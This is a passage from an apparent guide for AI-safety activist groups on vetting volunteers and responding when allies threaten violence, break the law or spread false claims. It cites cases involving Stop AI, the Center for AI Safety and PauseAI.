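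- What it is asking for, and how that would reduce the risk.
- The best argument against the demand.
- Which subjects it takes no position on, such as data centres' water use.
- That it rejects violence and threats, and why.
- Who answers journalists.

A five-minute conversation is enough to check this. Checking 40 volunteers takes about three hours and 20 minutes, so two people can do it in an evening.

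Groups sometimes have to disown an ally, but those that do it over every disagreement soon run out of allies. How they respond should depend on what the ally did.

| What the ally does | What to do |
|---|---|
| Threatens, plans or praises violence | Report any specific threat to the police, keep the messages, end all joint work and say so publicly the same day |
| Breaks the law peacefully, for example by blocking a door | Don't share a platform or a name, and explain the difference in methods if asked |
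| Repeats a false claim | Send a correction with its source, and stop sharing their material if they carry on |
| Attacks other campaigners personally | Ask them to stop, and object publicly if people could take them to be speaking for you |
| Wants a different law | Work together on any bill that both support, and keep separate demands |

Stop AI disowned one of its founders in November 2025. He had allegedly assaulted another leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence, and he then went missing. After callers told police that he had threatened to kill people at OpenAI, the company told staff at its headquarters to shelter in place. Stop AI had notified security at AI companies and issued a public warning, which appears in *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. It also wrote to him, asking him to let them know he was safe and saying that, as far as it knew,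 he hadn't yet done anything he couldn't come back from.

It is better still to notice before appointing someone. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman just over two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut the race down. The clips came from a podcast, so the center might have found the remarks by spending an afternoon listening to it before hiring him.

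A public statement should contain only what the group has checked. "He was never a member" is risky if nobody has searched the mailing list, the chat server and the attendance sheets, because a journalist who finds his name there will doubt the rest of the statement. PauseAI's exact count of 34 messages was more convincing than a flat denial would have been. Banning someone protects the group, but it may cut an unwell person off from the last people arguing with them. Unless there is a threat for the police to handle, a member who knows the person should phone them and, if the call goes badly, contact a mental health crisis line.
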